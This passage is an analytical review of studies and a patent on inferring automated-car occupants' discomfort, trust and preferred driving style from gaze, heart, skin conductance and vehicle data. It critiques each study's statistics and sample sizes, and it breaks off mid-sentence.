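Heat raises skin conductance too. Among Beggiato and colleagues' participants, skin conductance climbed steadily throughout the drive, probably because they were getting warm. Once the team removed this trend, discomfort made almost no difference to the readings. But they measured at the outer wrist with a consumer wristband, and the wrist is much less sensitive than the fingers, so the result may be due more to the device than to skin conductance itself. Finger electrodes get in the way of anyone using their hands, which led Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues (2025) to test the chest, back and forehead in *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations*.

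### Heartbeat

Electrodes on the chest pick up the electrical activity of each heartbeat, and an optical sensor in a watch can detect the pulse of blood that follows. Both give a series of intervals between beats, $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the average interval in milliseconds. Heart rate variability, in its simplest form, is the standard deviation of the intervals:

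$$\text{HRV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i-\bar{t}\right)^2}$$

Beggiato and colleagues analysed the intervals between heartbeats with RMSSD, a measure that distinguishes a wavering heart rate from one that is rising smoothly. RMSSD is the square root of the average squared difference between each interval and the next. For example, intervals of 800, 820, 780, 810 and 790 milliseconds average 800, or 75 beats per minute, and have a standard deviation of 15.8 milliseconds. If the same intervals occur in descending order, the heart rate rises smoothly but the standard deviation is still 15.8. RMSSD falls from 28.7 milliseconds in the original order to 10 in the descending order.

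Beggiato and colleagues found that heart rate variability fell during discomfort, as it does in textbook accounts of stress. Heart rate also fell, although in those accounts it rises, and it recovered only some seconds after the discomfort had ended. They suggest that the participants were bracing to act. Mathôt describes much the same pattern as the body's standard reaction to a sudden event, in which the head turns, sweating starts, the pupils widen and the heart slows. A system that relied on a rise in heart rate would therefore have missed these participants' discomfort.

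Measuring heart rate variability also takes time. According to *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, the standard deviation tends to increase with the length of the recording, so values from recordings of different lengths aren't comparable. Zheng and colleagues calculated it over whole events, which on average held about 30 beats at a typical heart rate. If events varied in length, variability would have tended to be higher in the longer ones, whatever the person felt. Short recordings do contain some information. In *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics*, Gu, Zarubin and Martsberger (2023) found that the standard deviation could distinguish mental arithmetic from the first minute of a memory task, though a minute is still far longer than most encounters with a pedestrian.

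### Putting different people on one scale

Resting heart rate, sweating and grip strength vary so much between people that raw values mean little. Researchers therefore standardise each signal for each person:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A heart rate of 80 is unusual for someone who averages 65 with a standard deviation of 5 ($z = 3$), but not for someone who averages 80 ($z = 0$).

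If a person is uneasy for the whole drive, standardising removes the unease from the scores because it becomes part of their mean. The method therefore suits brief reactions better than lasting moods or traits. A car also has to calculate the mean from past data alone, whereas Beggiato and colleagues standardised recordings that continued for ten seconds after the discomfort had ended. For live use, they propose comparing each new value with the previous 5 to 10 seconds, but this would miss any slower change.

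### Arousal has no direction

Psychologists distinguish arousal (how activated a person is) from valence (how pleasant the experience feels). Most bodily signals follow arousal. Skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size respond similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and workload, as van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function*, a systematic review, also found that pupils widen both when people enjoy what they see and when they dislike it.

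If a driver's pupils widen and palms begin to sweat as the car pulls out to overtake, the driver could be frightened and want more room. But they could also be enjoying the acceleration or concentrating on the mirror, and then a more cautious car would be a mistake. A driver with low arousal may be content, or may be bored and want the car to go faster. Facial expressions may not reliably show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant either, as van Elburg and colleagues' software hardly ever detected fear in drivers' faces.

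Motion sickness is a confounder that simulators can easily understate, since many of them don't move. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied it in a real electric car in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity of motion sickness*. Ten passengers sat in the back for a 13-kilometre drive and rated their symptoms on six kinds of road. Average skin conductance, heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing all changed with sickness, and a simple statistical model could detect sickness from these signals with 81 per cent accuracy. The researchers chose people prone to motion sickness, so the signals may be weaker in the general population. Other teams use three of these four signals to detect discomfort with a driving style, so motion sickness could still be mistaken for that discomfort.

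Sickness and fear call for different changes in driving. A system that mistook sickness for fear would sometimes still respond correctly, because someone who feels sick may well want a gentler ride. But a longer gap to the car ahead, which might reassure a frightened driver, would not address sickness caused by a winding road. Tang and colleagues found that S-bends caused the most sickness, and they cite research in which sickness became more likely once braking exceeded 0.75 m/s². Even the most cautious of Zheng and colleagues' four driving styles could brake at twice that rate.

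### Combining the signals

The most direct way to combine signals is to put all the features into one model, as Zheng and colleagues did with 89 features per event. The model can learn how signals interact, for example that wide pupils mean more when the palms are also sweating. But it needs many examples to learn such combinations reliably, and it needs a way to handle missing data when a sensor drops out.

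Another approach is to build a separate model for each signal and combine their outputs. Beggiato and colleagues suggest doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things affect which, with a probability attached to each link. For example, suppose people are uncomfortable in one event out of five, so the odds of discomfort are 1 to 4, and that wide pupils are three times as common when people are uncomfortable and a slowing heart twice as common. If both occur, the odds become $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 2 = 1.5$, a probability of 60 per cent. With wide pupils alone, the probability would be 43 per cent.

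Multiplying in this way assumes that the signals are independent once you know whether the person is comfortable, which they usually aren't. A sudden horn from another car both widens the pupils and slows the heart, so the calculation counts one shock as two pieces of evidence. Designers can allow for this by adding arousal to the network as a common cause, but they then have to estimate more probabilities from the same data.

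A model can also estimate an intermediate state, such as trust, before predicting preference. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to predict trust from the sensors, then gave its predictions to a second model that predicted preference. They trained the second model on predicted trust rather than people's real answers, because only predictions would be available for a new driver. This brought a small improvement. The trust estimate adds no information beyond the sensor data, so any benefit must come from the extra survey answers used in training. The approach also depends on sensors being able to track trust. In a simulator study, Petkac, Sato and colleagues found that people's reported trust diverged from objective measures of it (*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*).

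### What the car already knows

Arousal alone doesn't show whether a person wants the car to drive more cautiously or more assertively, but context can help. A driver who tenses up close behind a lorry probably wants a bigger gap, while a restless foot in slow traffic probably means impatience. Beggiato and colleagues noticed that people pressed themselves back into the seat as they neared the lorry, and propose that a detector should count this movement only when a vehicle is close ahead. The current style also matters because a car already at its most assertive setting can only become more cautious.

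The type of event changes how the same motion feels. In van Elburg and colleagues' moving simulator, 32 people turned a knob from 0 to 10 to show how comfortable they were as the car took a bend and stopped at a stop sign. A crossing pedestrian made no difference to comfort when the driving style was calm, but doubled the loss of comfort when it was more dynamic. The car braked in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian, so a model that had only the car's motion could not have distinguished the two kinds of stop.

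To see how much a body sensor adds to the car's own data, van Elburg and colleagues trained models to predict the knob's position, which they treat as a rating of perceived risk. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one to two points of the rating.

| Model's input | Correct predictions | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Car's acceleration | 62.9% | 1.33 |
| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 |
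| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 |

Adding skin conductance to data on the car's own motion increased what the model could predict by about two percentage points, but made the average error slightly worse. The comparison favors the motion data because every participant experienced the same few recorded drives, so the model could learn how people typically rated each moment. On an unfamiliar road it would have no such averages, and the driver's own reactions might improve its predictions more.

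## A simulator experiment that inferred the preferred style directly

Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict answers to the preference question, and it was right 77 per cent of the time for people outside its training data. Always predicting "the same" would have been right 71 per cent of the time, so the model improved on that by only 6 percentage points, and not all of the improvement came from sensors on the driver.

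### The drives and the four styles

Participants sat at a gaming wheel and pedals facing three 45-inch televisions, which showed a simulated town. Each person took the six automated drives and one manual drive of about ten minutes. On each automated drive, the car passed through 16 junctions, with an event at every other one. The events came in random order.

The researchers asked participants to press the accelerator or brake whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, and recorded any press as a takeover. The automation resumed once the participant had pressed neither pedal for two seconds.

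The four driving styles had these settings:

| Setting | Most cautious | Fairly cautious | Fairly assertive | Most assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum braking (m/s²) | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Wait at a stop sign (s) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Minimum distance to decelerate, from a car (m) | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| The same, from a pedestrian (m) | 12.5 | 15 | 22 | 28 |
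| The same, at a junction (m) | 5 | 8 | 15 | 20 |

The last two rows are puzzling. The more cautious styles have longer distances from other cars, as expected, but shorter distances from pedestrians and junctions. The pedestrian figures cannot be the distances at which the car starts to brake. A car travelling at 11 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the most cautious car had started braking 12.5 metres from a pedestrian, it would still have been travelling at 9 m/s (33 km/h) when it reached them.

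The numbers may be in the wrong columns, or the term may have a special meaning in the team's controller. If the more assertive cars did slow down sooner for pedestrians, that could help explain why Lee and colleagues found that participants wanted more assertive driving in pedestrian events.

### From 36 people to 932 answers

Survey answers changed the car's style in four of the six drives, but sensor data never changed it. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on the recordings afterwards, so no participant rode in a car that followed its predictions. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict people's answers, not whether they would enjoy a car that acted on those predictions.

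The team excluded eight of the 36 participants because of equipment faults and operator mistakes, such as a lost connection to the eye tracker. The remaining 28, with six drives of eight events each, could have provided 1,344 samples. The team used 932 of these (69 per cent) after excluding events with broken data.

Those exclusions could bias the results if data went missing more often in some states of mind than in others. The team also deleted gaze points outside the screens, although looking away from the road altogether may be one of the clearer signs of boredom.

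Participants asked for a more assertive car in only 70 of their 932 answers, an average of 2.5 per person, so the model had very few examples of this preference.

### Features, windows and the random forest

The team computed 89 features for each event:

| Group | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Eye gaze | 25 | position and speed of gaze, fixations, saccades, entropy over screen regions |
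| Objects looked at | 15 | share of time on road, cars, sky and so on, entropy over objects |
| Driving inputs | 12 | accelerator, brake and steering wheel |
| Heart and skin | 12 | heart rate and its variability, skin conductance |
| Foot position | 10 | distance from each pedal, number of approaches |
| Pupils | 8 | size of each pupil |
| Grip | 4 | force on the wheel |
| Drive information | 3 | current style, type of event, takeover |

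Most signals yielded four features: the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. To identify the objects people looked at, the team trained the image-recognition model on 5,550 frames from the simulator. Its labels overlapped with the correct ones by 96 per cent on average, but trees and cars look more alike in a simulator than on real streets.

Zheng and colleagues labelled the images after the experiment because labelling them live would have slowed the simulator down. They still conclude that real-time prediction would take little computing power. That is plausible for the final classifier but less obviously true of the image labelling, although an automated car already has to recognise what is in front of it.

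The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an event, such as whether the driver's gaze was low on the screen or the grip was steady, until it reaches one of the three answers. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of events, with only a few randomly chosen features available for each test, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest's prediction is roughly the answer that most trees reach.

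The team trained a separate forest for each of the four rounds of the cross-person test. Within the training data, they increased the number of "more cautious" and "more assertive" examples until all three answers were equally common. The usual method is to repeat existing examples, which would mean using each of the 70 requests for more assertiveness about nine times to match the 660 answers of "the same". Repetition gives rare answers more weight in training but adds no new information about them.

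Zheng and colleagues report that the best window for grip was three seconds, but they also list grip among the ten-second signals, so one of the two is presumably a mistake. They suggest that the best window length for each signal may indicate how long people need to decide which style they prefer. A simpler explanation is that the signals respond at different speeds, since pupils react within a second and sweat glands take several seconds.

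The paper gives the length of each window but not when it occurred during the event. If the one-second gaze window came just before the questions appeared, it would have captured where people looked after the pedestrian had gone and missed their reaction to the car's braking.

### Estimating trust first

Estimating trust before preference is difficult because a trust model's estimates are unrealistically accurate for the people it was trained on. A preference model trained on those estimates would rely on them too heavily and do worse with a new driver, whose trust is harder to estimate.

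Zheng and colleagues avoided this with a second round of splitting inside the training data. With 21 people in the training groups, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the 21 people into four smaller groups.
2. Train a trust model on three of them and use it to estimate trust in the fourth.
3. Rotate until all 21 people have a trust estimate from a model trained on others.
4. Train the preference model on the sensor features plus these estimates.
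5. For the seven test participants, estimate trust from their sensor data and then predict their preference.

The trust model correctly predicted whether trust had changed 71.22 per cent of the time and the level of trust 86.56 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer. If 85 per cent of the answers about trust level were the same, for example, the model would be barely more accurate than that guess.

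### Fifty-nine more correct answers

Here are the preference accuracies converted to numbers of answers. The conversion is approximate because the team averaged the accuracy over the four test groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 932 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "the same" | 70.8% | 660 |
| Random forest | 76.02% | about 709 |
| Random forest with trust estimates | 77.16% | about 719 |

The version with trust estimates makes about 213 mistakes, compared with 272 for always predicting "the same". This reduction of just over a fifth would be a respectable start if it held up with other people.

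Each participant contributed 33 events on average, so the gain in correct answers is smaller than the number of events from two people. A few unusual drivers could have made the model look considerably better or worse, and the paper doesn't report how accuracy varied between the four test groups. Trust estimates account for only about ten of the extra correct answers, too few to show that estimating trust helps.

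The team's tuning probably also inflated the model's score. They compared five window lengths for each kind of signal, kept the best, and then adjusted the forest "for best performance". They don't mention holding back another group of people to test the finished model. Choosing settings by their scores on the test groups favors lucky settings as well as good ones, so luck could easily account for a point or so of the gain.

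Accuracy may also understate the model's usefulness. Training on equal numbers of each answer makes a forest predict the rare answers more often, and some of those predictions will be wrong in events where "the same" would have been the safer guess. A forest trained on the original proportions might have been more accurate but less useful in a car.

In their conclusion, Zheng and colleagues give a higher figure for their best model, 79.86 per cent, or about 744 correct answers. They don't say which model this was. It may have used only selected features, since they discuss feature selection just before, but that is a guess. The better figure to cite is 77.16 per cent because the paper describes how the team obtained it.

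### Why accuracy hides the rare answers

Accuracy treats every answer alike, so the 660 people-and-event combinations in which nothing needed to change dominate it. Here are two imaginary models that both get 719 answers right:

| Correct predictions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "More cautious" (202 answers) | 79 | 120 |
| "The same" (660 answers) | 640 | 560 |
| "More assertive" (70 answers) | 0 | 39 |
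| Total | 719 | 719 |

Model A never identifies a driver who wants a livelier car, while Model B identifies more than half of them but would change the style in 100 events where the driver was satisfied. The share of correct predictions, averaged over the three answers, is 45 per cent for Model A, 67 per cent for Model B and 33 per cent for always predicting "the same". The paper doesn't report results for each answer separately, so readers can't tell which of the two the real model resembles more.

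Zheng and colleagues also report the area under the curve. For "more cautious", this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event in which the person wanted more caution than to one in which they did not. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means the model ranks every event correctly. Unlike with accuracy, a model can't score well on this measure by always choosing the most common answer.

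The three areas were 0.87, 0.78 and 0.73. If the paper lists them in the same order as the answers, they are for "more cautious", "the same" and "more assertive" respectively. All three are well above 0.5, which suggests that the features contain information about preference. They are better evidence of this than the accuracy figure.

Even with an area of 0.73, a car would raise many false alarms, because only 70 of the 932 answers are "more assertive". With a typically shaped curve, a threshold that catches 60 per cent of these requests also produces false alarms in 27 per cent of the other events. That means 42 correct detections and 233 false alarms, so about 85 per cent of the car's detections of a driver wanting to go faster would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the people who were getting impatient.

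### What the signals looked like

The team compared events in which people wanted a different driving style to events in which they wanted the same style, to see which signals went with each preference.

| Signal | Wanted more caution | Wanted more assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | middle of the screen, more on the road and cars, spread over more kinds of object | lower on the screen, where the car's interior was, and more on the sky |
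| Skin and pupils | more skin conductance responses | pupil size varied more |
| Hands and feet | no clear difference in grip | steadier grip, foot closer to the brake and moving less |

Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a difference between busy and idle drivers. In their view, people who have to keep checking the road and traffic are working hard and want the car to drive more calmly, while people who are gazing at the sky have lost interest and want to arrive sooner. They also attribute the changes in pupil size to disengagement.

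This explanation is plausible, and the gaze results fit it best. But changes in light could also explain the pupil result, because a driver's pupils change size when they look back and forth between a bright sky and a darker car interior, whatever their mood. If so, pupil size adds little to the gaze data.

The type of event could also produce some of these patterns. Traffic events put more cars on the screen, so people look at cars more. If people also want more caution in traffic events than in pedestrian events, as Lee and colleagues found, looking at cars will correlate with wanting caution even if gaze carries no information about the person. The car's current style can have the same effect, since the team's own explanation suggests that assertive driving makes people both check the traffic and want more caution. The comparisons did not adjust for event type or the car's current style.

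The number of comparisons is another problem. Two tests for each of 89 features makes 178 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine would come out as significant by chance even if no signal were related to preference. The team shows ten sensor features with significant differences and describes them as only some of the results, so the total may be well above nine. They don't mention correcting for multiple tests. The strictest common correction would divide 0.05 by 178 and accept only p-values below about 0.0003.

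The team used Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to differ in size and spread but assumes that every sample is independent. These samples came from 28 people who each answered dozens of times. Suppose five people made most of the 70 requests for more assertiveness and also tended to rest a foot on the brake. The test would then show a link between foot position and preference that only reflected the habits of those five people. The team standardised the physiological and grip signals for each person, which reduces this problem, but describes no such step for foot position or gaze. The habits of a few people may therefore explain the odd result that people with a foot near the brake wanted a *more* assertive car.

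Mixed-effects models, which Sajedinia and colleagues used on the programme's survey data, would have shown which sensor patterns hold within individuals. A car would need such patterns to detect when one driver's preference changes.

### How much the sensors added

The team also ran an ablation study, removing one group of features at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Removing the drive information (the current style, the type of event and any takeover) lowered accuracy most, even though it makes up only three of the 89 features. Among the sensor groups, gaze, heart and skin signals, and the objects people looked at mattered most, with the losses spread fairly evenly.

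The car's current style helps predict people's answers because they answered relative to it. As an invented example, suppose that 120 of the 932 events took place in the most assertive style, and that people asked for more caution in 80 of them and no change in the other 40. A rule that predicted "more cautious" whenever the car was in that style would get 40 more answers right than always predicting "the same", without using any measurements of the driver. That gain would be two thirds of the real model's.

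Takeovers are informative for a different reason. Participants were told to press a pedal when they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, so many of those who wanted a change had already pressed one before the question appeared. Inferring their preference from that press is still implicit, since nobody had asked about style, but it requires only the ordinary pedals.

The paper doesn't report results for a forest trained on the three drive features alone, which would show how much the sensors contribute. Removing the sensor groups one at a time can't show this, because the groups overlap. Without the pupil data, for instance, the forest can still use skin conductance as a sign of arousal, so the loss from removing either may be small even though the two together are useful. The ablation could therefore understate the sensors' combined contribution. Equally, the drive features might account for nearly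 all of the 59 extra correct answers.

The team also built a set of ten features by repeatedly adding whichever one helped most. The final set had four gaze features, three from the accelerator and the foot near it, and one each from the right pupil, skin conductance and grip. It included none of the three drive features, which seems to favour the sensors, but it may contain much of the drive information in another form. Two of the ten were the maximum and standard deviation of the accelerator signal, which would reflect a takeover on that pedal. They may also reflect how briskly the automation was driving, if the recording included its commands. With 89 candidate features and 28 people, a slightly different sample might also have produced quite a different ten.

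Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single signal dominates and that combining many gives more robust predictions. That may well be true when the sensors are compared with each other, but it doesn't show that a car needs the sensors.

### The same task without body sensors

The patent *Adaptive trust calibration* describes a competing approach from the same programme. Its predictor is a small neural network called a gated recurrent unit, which carries a memory from one event to the next. The inputs are the car's current style $s_k$, the type of the coming event $e_k$, and whether the driver pressed the accelerator, the brake or neither in the previous event, $t_{k-1}$. The network estimates the probability of each of the three survey answers, and the car chooses the style most likely to get "the same":

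$$s_k^{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{s_k}\; p(\text{"the same"} \mid s_k, e_k, t_{k-1})$$

For example, suppose a crossing is coming up and the network estimates the probability of "the same" at 60 per cent for the most cautious style, 78 for the fairly cautious, 70 for the fairly assertive and 45 for the most assertive. The car would approach the crossing in the fairly cautious style.

This approach has two practical advantages over the sensor model. It selects a style before the event, whereas pupils and sweat can only show a reaction once the event is under way. It can also compare all four styles, while a prediction of "more cautious" doesn't show how much the car should change. In the version the patent describes, the network needs one survey answer near the start of each drive to set its memory to suit the person, but this is a small burden compared with wearing a glove and eye-tracking glasses.

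The inventors trained the network on the entire dataset and report no accuracy for new people, so there is no way to tell whether the random forest, with its 89 features, does better.

### New drivers, young drivers

Even in the cross-person test, standardising the physiological and grip signals required an average and a standard deviation for every person, including those in the test groups. With a new owner, the car would first have to collect enough data to calculate these.

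Measuring a driver's average signals for calibration demands much less of the driver than a survey, since the car only has to record them. The ten-minute manual drive in the experiment might be long enough. The averages could soon go out of date, though, because resting pulse and sweating differ between a cold morning and a hot afternoon. A driver who was nervous during calibration would also look unusually calm later.

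The participants were also similar to each other. The study was open to licensed drivers aged 18 to 65, but the oldest participant was 38. Participants received a $20 gift card or course credit, so many were presumably students. The test therefore measures how well a model trained on some young adults works for other young adults. The bodily signals that go with each preference might be different in older drivers.

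Zheng and colleagues name the small amount of data as their main limitation, and acknowledge that they can't tell which event triggered a change in preference. Someone who asks for more caution after a pedestrian event may still be thinking about a left turn a minute earlier. The model then learns to connect the request with gaze and pulse data from the wrong period, and processing the signals more carefully won't fix this. The team proposes studying how signals and events line up over time, and testing deep learning. The timing work seems more promising, since deep learning usually needs more examples than a random forest and the dataset has only 70 examples of the rarest answer.

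### From the experiment to a patent

US patent 12,246,739, *Adaptive driving style*, covers the two-step method. The application dates from August 2022, about three months before the team presented the paper at a conference, and the patent followed in March 2025. Its main claims combine a trust model trained by rotating through groups, a preference model that uses the trust model and at least two sensor signals, and a controller that adjusts the accelerator, brakes or steering to suit the predicted preference.

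That last part goes beyond the experiment, in which survey answers controlled the style. The patent also describes alerting the driver to the predicted preference through a display, sound or touch. This would give drivers a chance to notice a wrong prediction, but frequent alerts could become as tiresome as the questions the predictions were meant to replace. The patent includes no trial of the complete system and no figures for how well it works.

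One of the dependent claims blurs the paper's distinction between trust and preference. It trains the trust model on people's stated preferences, whereas the experiment trained it on their answers about trust. Under that claim, the system would predict preference twice, and the prediction labelled "trust" would not measure how far the person relies on the car.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the prediction of preferred style from gaze, grip and physiology with new participants. More recent work on preference relies largely on what drivers choose to tell the car. *Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers’ Feedback* (2025) addresses how drivers recognise and communicate the style they want, about which little is known. *Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* (2025) reports a survey in North America that found strong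 demand for customisable cars, and proposes a system that learns preferences through conversation.

Honda plans driver assistance that will learn each driver's tendencies and overtake gently or nimbly to match. It will also let drivers choose whether the car keeps to the left, right or centre of its lane. A car could learn these kinds of tendencies from manual driving and pedal presses, without measuring the driver's pulse or pupils.

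## Simulator studies that inferred comfort or trust

Zheng and colleagues asked people how the car should change its driving. Most other simulator studies ask how comfortable people feel or how much they trust the car, and train a model to predict comfort or trust. One reason is that discomfort labels are easier to collect. Asking about preference interrupts the ride, but people can report discomfort during it by squeezing a lever, which gives a reading many times a second. Researchers can also easily produce discomfort on demand by making the car brake late.

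### When discomfort means "drive more cautiously"

Discomfort is a reason to drive more cautiously only if the car's driving caused it, that driving was too assertive rather than too timid, and the person would accept a slower ride to reduce it. Experiments with very late braking nearly guarantee the first two conditions, but these may not hold in ordinary traffic.

*An Integrated Model for User State Detection of Subjective Discomfort* (Niermann et al., 2021) describes a study in which 50 people rode 7 km in the passenger seat of a simulator, mostly through a town, and pressed a lever to report discomfort from 0 to 100. Reported discomfort peaked when the car moved into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle and when it approached a red light without braking. The car didn't brake because it had data showing that the light would turn green in time.

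Discomfort was associated with high speed at the traffic lights, but with low speed and a distant oncoming vehicle during overtaking. Niermann and colleagues explain that people were most uneasy at the start of overtaking, when the car slowed behind the obstacle and they didn't know whether it would pull out in time. By the time the oncoming vehicle was close, they had passed the obstacle. If the car had responded by staying behind the obstacle for longer, it would probably have made the discomfort worse. At the lights, a slower approach might have helped, but so might a message that the light was about to change.

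People do not always prefer a defensive car, even in a frightening situation. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Peintner and colleagues (2024) in which pedestrians crossed in front of an aggressive or a defensive car. Which car people preferred depended strongly on the kind of crossing.

A bored or impatient person may report no discomfort or distrust and leave the lever alone, just as a contented person does. Both get the same label, so a model trained on the lever data can't learn to suggest a livelier style for the bored or impatient person. At best, it can distinguish people who want more cautious driving from people who reported no complaint.

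### Late braking behind a lorry

Several later discomfort detectors build on the 2018 experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in Chemnitz. The automated car drove at 100 km/h towards a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, began braking 9 metres behind it, and came within 4.2 metres. At the lorry's speed that is a gap of 0.19 seconds, about a fifth of the shortest gap setting on Kia's cruise control. The pedals and steering wheel had no effect. Each of the 40 participants experienced this approach three times in a three-minute ride and three more times about two months later.

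Participants pressed the lever in 208 of the 240 approaches. In the other 32, they reported no discomfort, even when the back of a lorry was 4 metres away.

Beggiato and colleagues recommend that a detector use the clearest changes during discomfort, which were wider pupils, a slower heart rate and the movement back into the seat. They suggest thresholds such as a heart rate 0.3 standard deviations below its recent level. They consider blinks and heart rate variability too unstable over a few seconds. The eye results come from about 65 episodes, compared with about 200 for the heart results, because people with glasses couldn't wear the eye tracker and the team didn't use it in the second session.

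These are average changes over many episodes, and the 2018 article gives no detection rate. Kretzschmar, Pichler and Beggiato (2022), in *Detection of Discomfort in Automated Driving via Stochastic Approximation*, calculated one from the same experiment, using pupil size, heart rate, head position and the time since the last blink from 20 people. Their model grouped similar moments and labelled each group comfortable or uncomfortable by the majority of its members. It then gave each new moment the label of the nearest group.

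In the cross-person test, the model was 67.2 per cent accurate. It detected 64.3 per cent of uncomfortable moments (recall), but only 27.0 per cent of its alarms were correct (precision).

Together these three figures imply that people were uncomfortable about 16 per cent of the time. (This is approximate, because the team averaged each figure over participants.) In a three-minute ride, the results look roughly like this:

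| | Model says uncomfortable | Model says comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Person uncomfortable | 18 s | 10 s |
| Person comfortable | 49 s | 103 s |

The model is less accurate than always guessing "comfortable", which would be right about 84 per cent of the time. But that baseline would never detect discomfort, so lower accuracy alone is not a reason to dismiss the model. The false alarms are a more serious problem. If a car slowed down at every alarm, nearly three in four slowdowns would be unnecessary, even in an experiment with one extreme situation, constant lighting and no other source of alarm.

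Kretzschmar and colleagues also expected a model trained on one person's data to suit that person better. They trained personal models on the first two approaches to the lorry and tested them on the third. Recall fell to 53.8 per cent, with precision still below 30. Models trained on other people's data from the same approach as the test did better, with recall between 73 and 78 per cent and precision between 27 and 35 across the three approaches. The team concludes that models should specialise in situations rather than people. But the three approaches were identical, so the "situations" differed only in what the person had already experienced. The personal models also had very little discomfort to learn from, perhaps 15 seconds each.

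Discomfort may be fairly stable over time. Beggiato and colleagues found almost no habituation, either within a ride or after two months. In a later long-term study, they also found that people's perception of discomfort was rather stable, and they recommended selectable driving styles, real-time adaptation or both. If discomfort is stable, a car could learn over many rides what makes its owner uncomfortable, and wouldn't have to rely on detecting each episode as it happened.

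### Smiles after a fright

Facial expressions seem promising because fear and delight look different on a face, whereas pulse and sweat respond to any kind of arousal. In *Comfort Assessment in Automated Vehicles*, the thesis behind the study with calm and dynamic driving, van Elburg (2024) predicted that facial expressions would improve estimates of comfort, because comfort differs between people in the same situation and vehicle data doesn't capture those differences. Van Elburg expected fear and surprise to be the clearest signs of discomfort.

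The published study analysed faces in the least comfortable of its four conditions, in which the car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed. Of the 24 people whose recordings were usable, 15 kept a neutral face both times they experienced this condition. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and received only 0.19 per cent of the software's total confidence scores.

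Passengers typically smiled after the pedestrian had crossed, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the smiles expressed relief. A car that treated smiles as approval would therefore learn to repeat the braking that had alarmed its passenger.

Measurement problems may explain some of this. The software is relatively poor at recognising fear, which it tends to label as sadness or surprise, and eye-tracking glasses covered part of the face. Another program the team tried labelled everything neutral, even when someone pulled exaggerated faces at the webcam. However, the researchers also checked the main program's output against the video by eye and found no obvious expressions that it had missed. They cite an earlier simulator study by Wintersberger and colleagues (2016) in which 94 per cent of facial images were neutral and none showed fear.

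Facial expressions also changed with repetition. Only one of the people who reacted the first time did so with the same intensity the second time, while comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent. A system that relied on facial expressions would therefore work poorly for a commuter who finds the same junction unpleasant every morning.

### What the body adds to the car's motion

Van Elburg and colleagues' comparison of skin conductance and vehicle data is more informative with the training errors included. The figures are average errors in points on the knob's 0-to-10 scale. "Time to collision" is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed.

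| Input | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.306 | 1.330 |
| Skin conductance | 1.234 | 1.660 |
| Both | 1.321 | 1.352 |
| Both, plus time to collision | 1.029 | 1.426 |

Every participant felt the same recorded accelerations, so a model given only those accelerations can predict only a typical rating for each moment. Its error of about 1.3 points is therefore roughly how much individuals' ratings differ from the typical rating. To be useful, body signals would have to explain these differences, but adding skin conductance didn't reduce the error.

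Models trained on skin conductance alone fitted the training data better than those trained on acceleration, but did much worse on the test data. When van Elburg and colleagues trained the models for longer, the fit improved far more with skin conductance than with acceleration. They take this as evidence that skin conductance helps to predict individual ratings. The evidence is weak because skin conductance differs on every ride, which gives a model something to memorise, whereas the accelerations were repeated. Adding time to collision also improved the fit in training and worsened it in testing.

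The researchers acknowledge that the training and test data contained very similar or even identical samples, so they couldn't properly test how well the model would work outside the experiment. They divided short stretches of data between the two sets, and the same person could appear in both. They also tested across people, leaving out one participant at a time. In this test, predictions from skin conductance rose and fell with the real ratings to some extent for all 14 people, and the relationship was statistically significant for 11. Predictions from the car's motion followed the ratings much more closely, and combining the two made little difference.

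Correlation is a lenient measure here. If everyone turns the knob down at the same bend, a model that has learned the bend's usual effect will produce predictions that correlate quite well with a new participant's ratings, even if it has detected nothing about that person.

In another analysis, the size and timing of the largest sweat response in each ride correctly classified the driving style as calm or dynamic 74.3 per cent of the time. This confirms that the body responds to driving style, but the classification is no use to a car, which always has data on the style it is using. Timing may have made classification easier, because a faster car reaches the bend and the stop sign sooner.

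The most careful test of a discomfort model comes from a larger experiment at Chemnitz. *Discomfort detection during automated driving using temporal transformers* (2025) used data from 80 people, with 56 for training, 8 for tuning and 16 for testing. The model was a neural network that learns which parts of recent data matter most for a forecast. It used gaze, pupil, heart, traffic and vehicle data from the previous few seconds to predict the discomfort lever's position over the next four. It also received the car's movements for those four seconds, which is reasonable because an automated car plans its movements in advance. Five seconds of past data gave better results than eight.

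The team measured the fit with $R^2$, which compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average:

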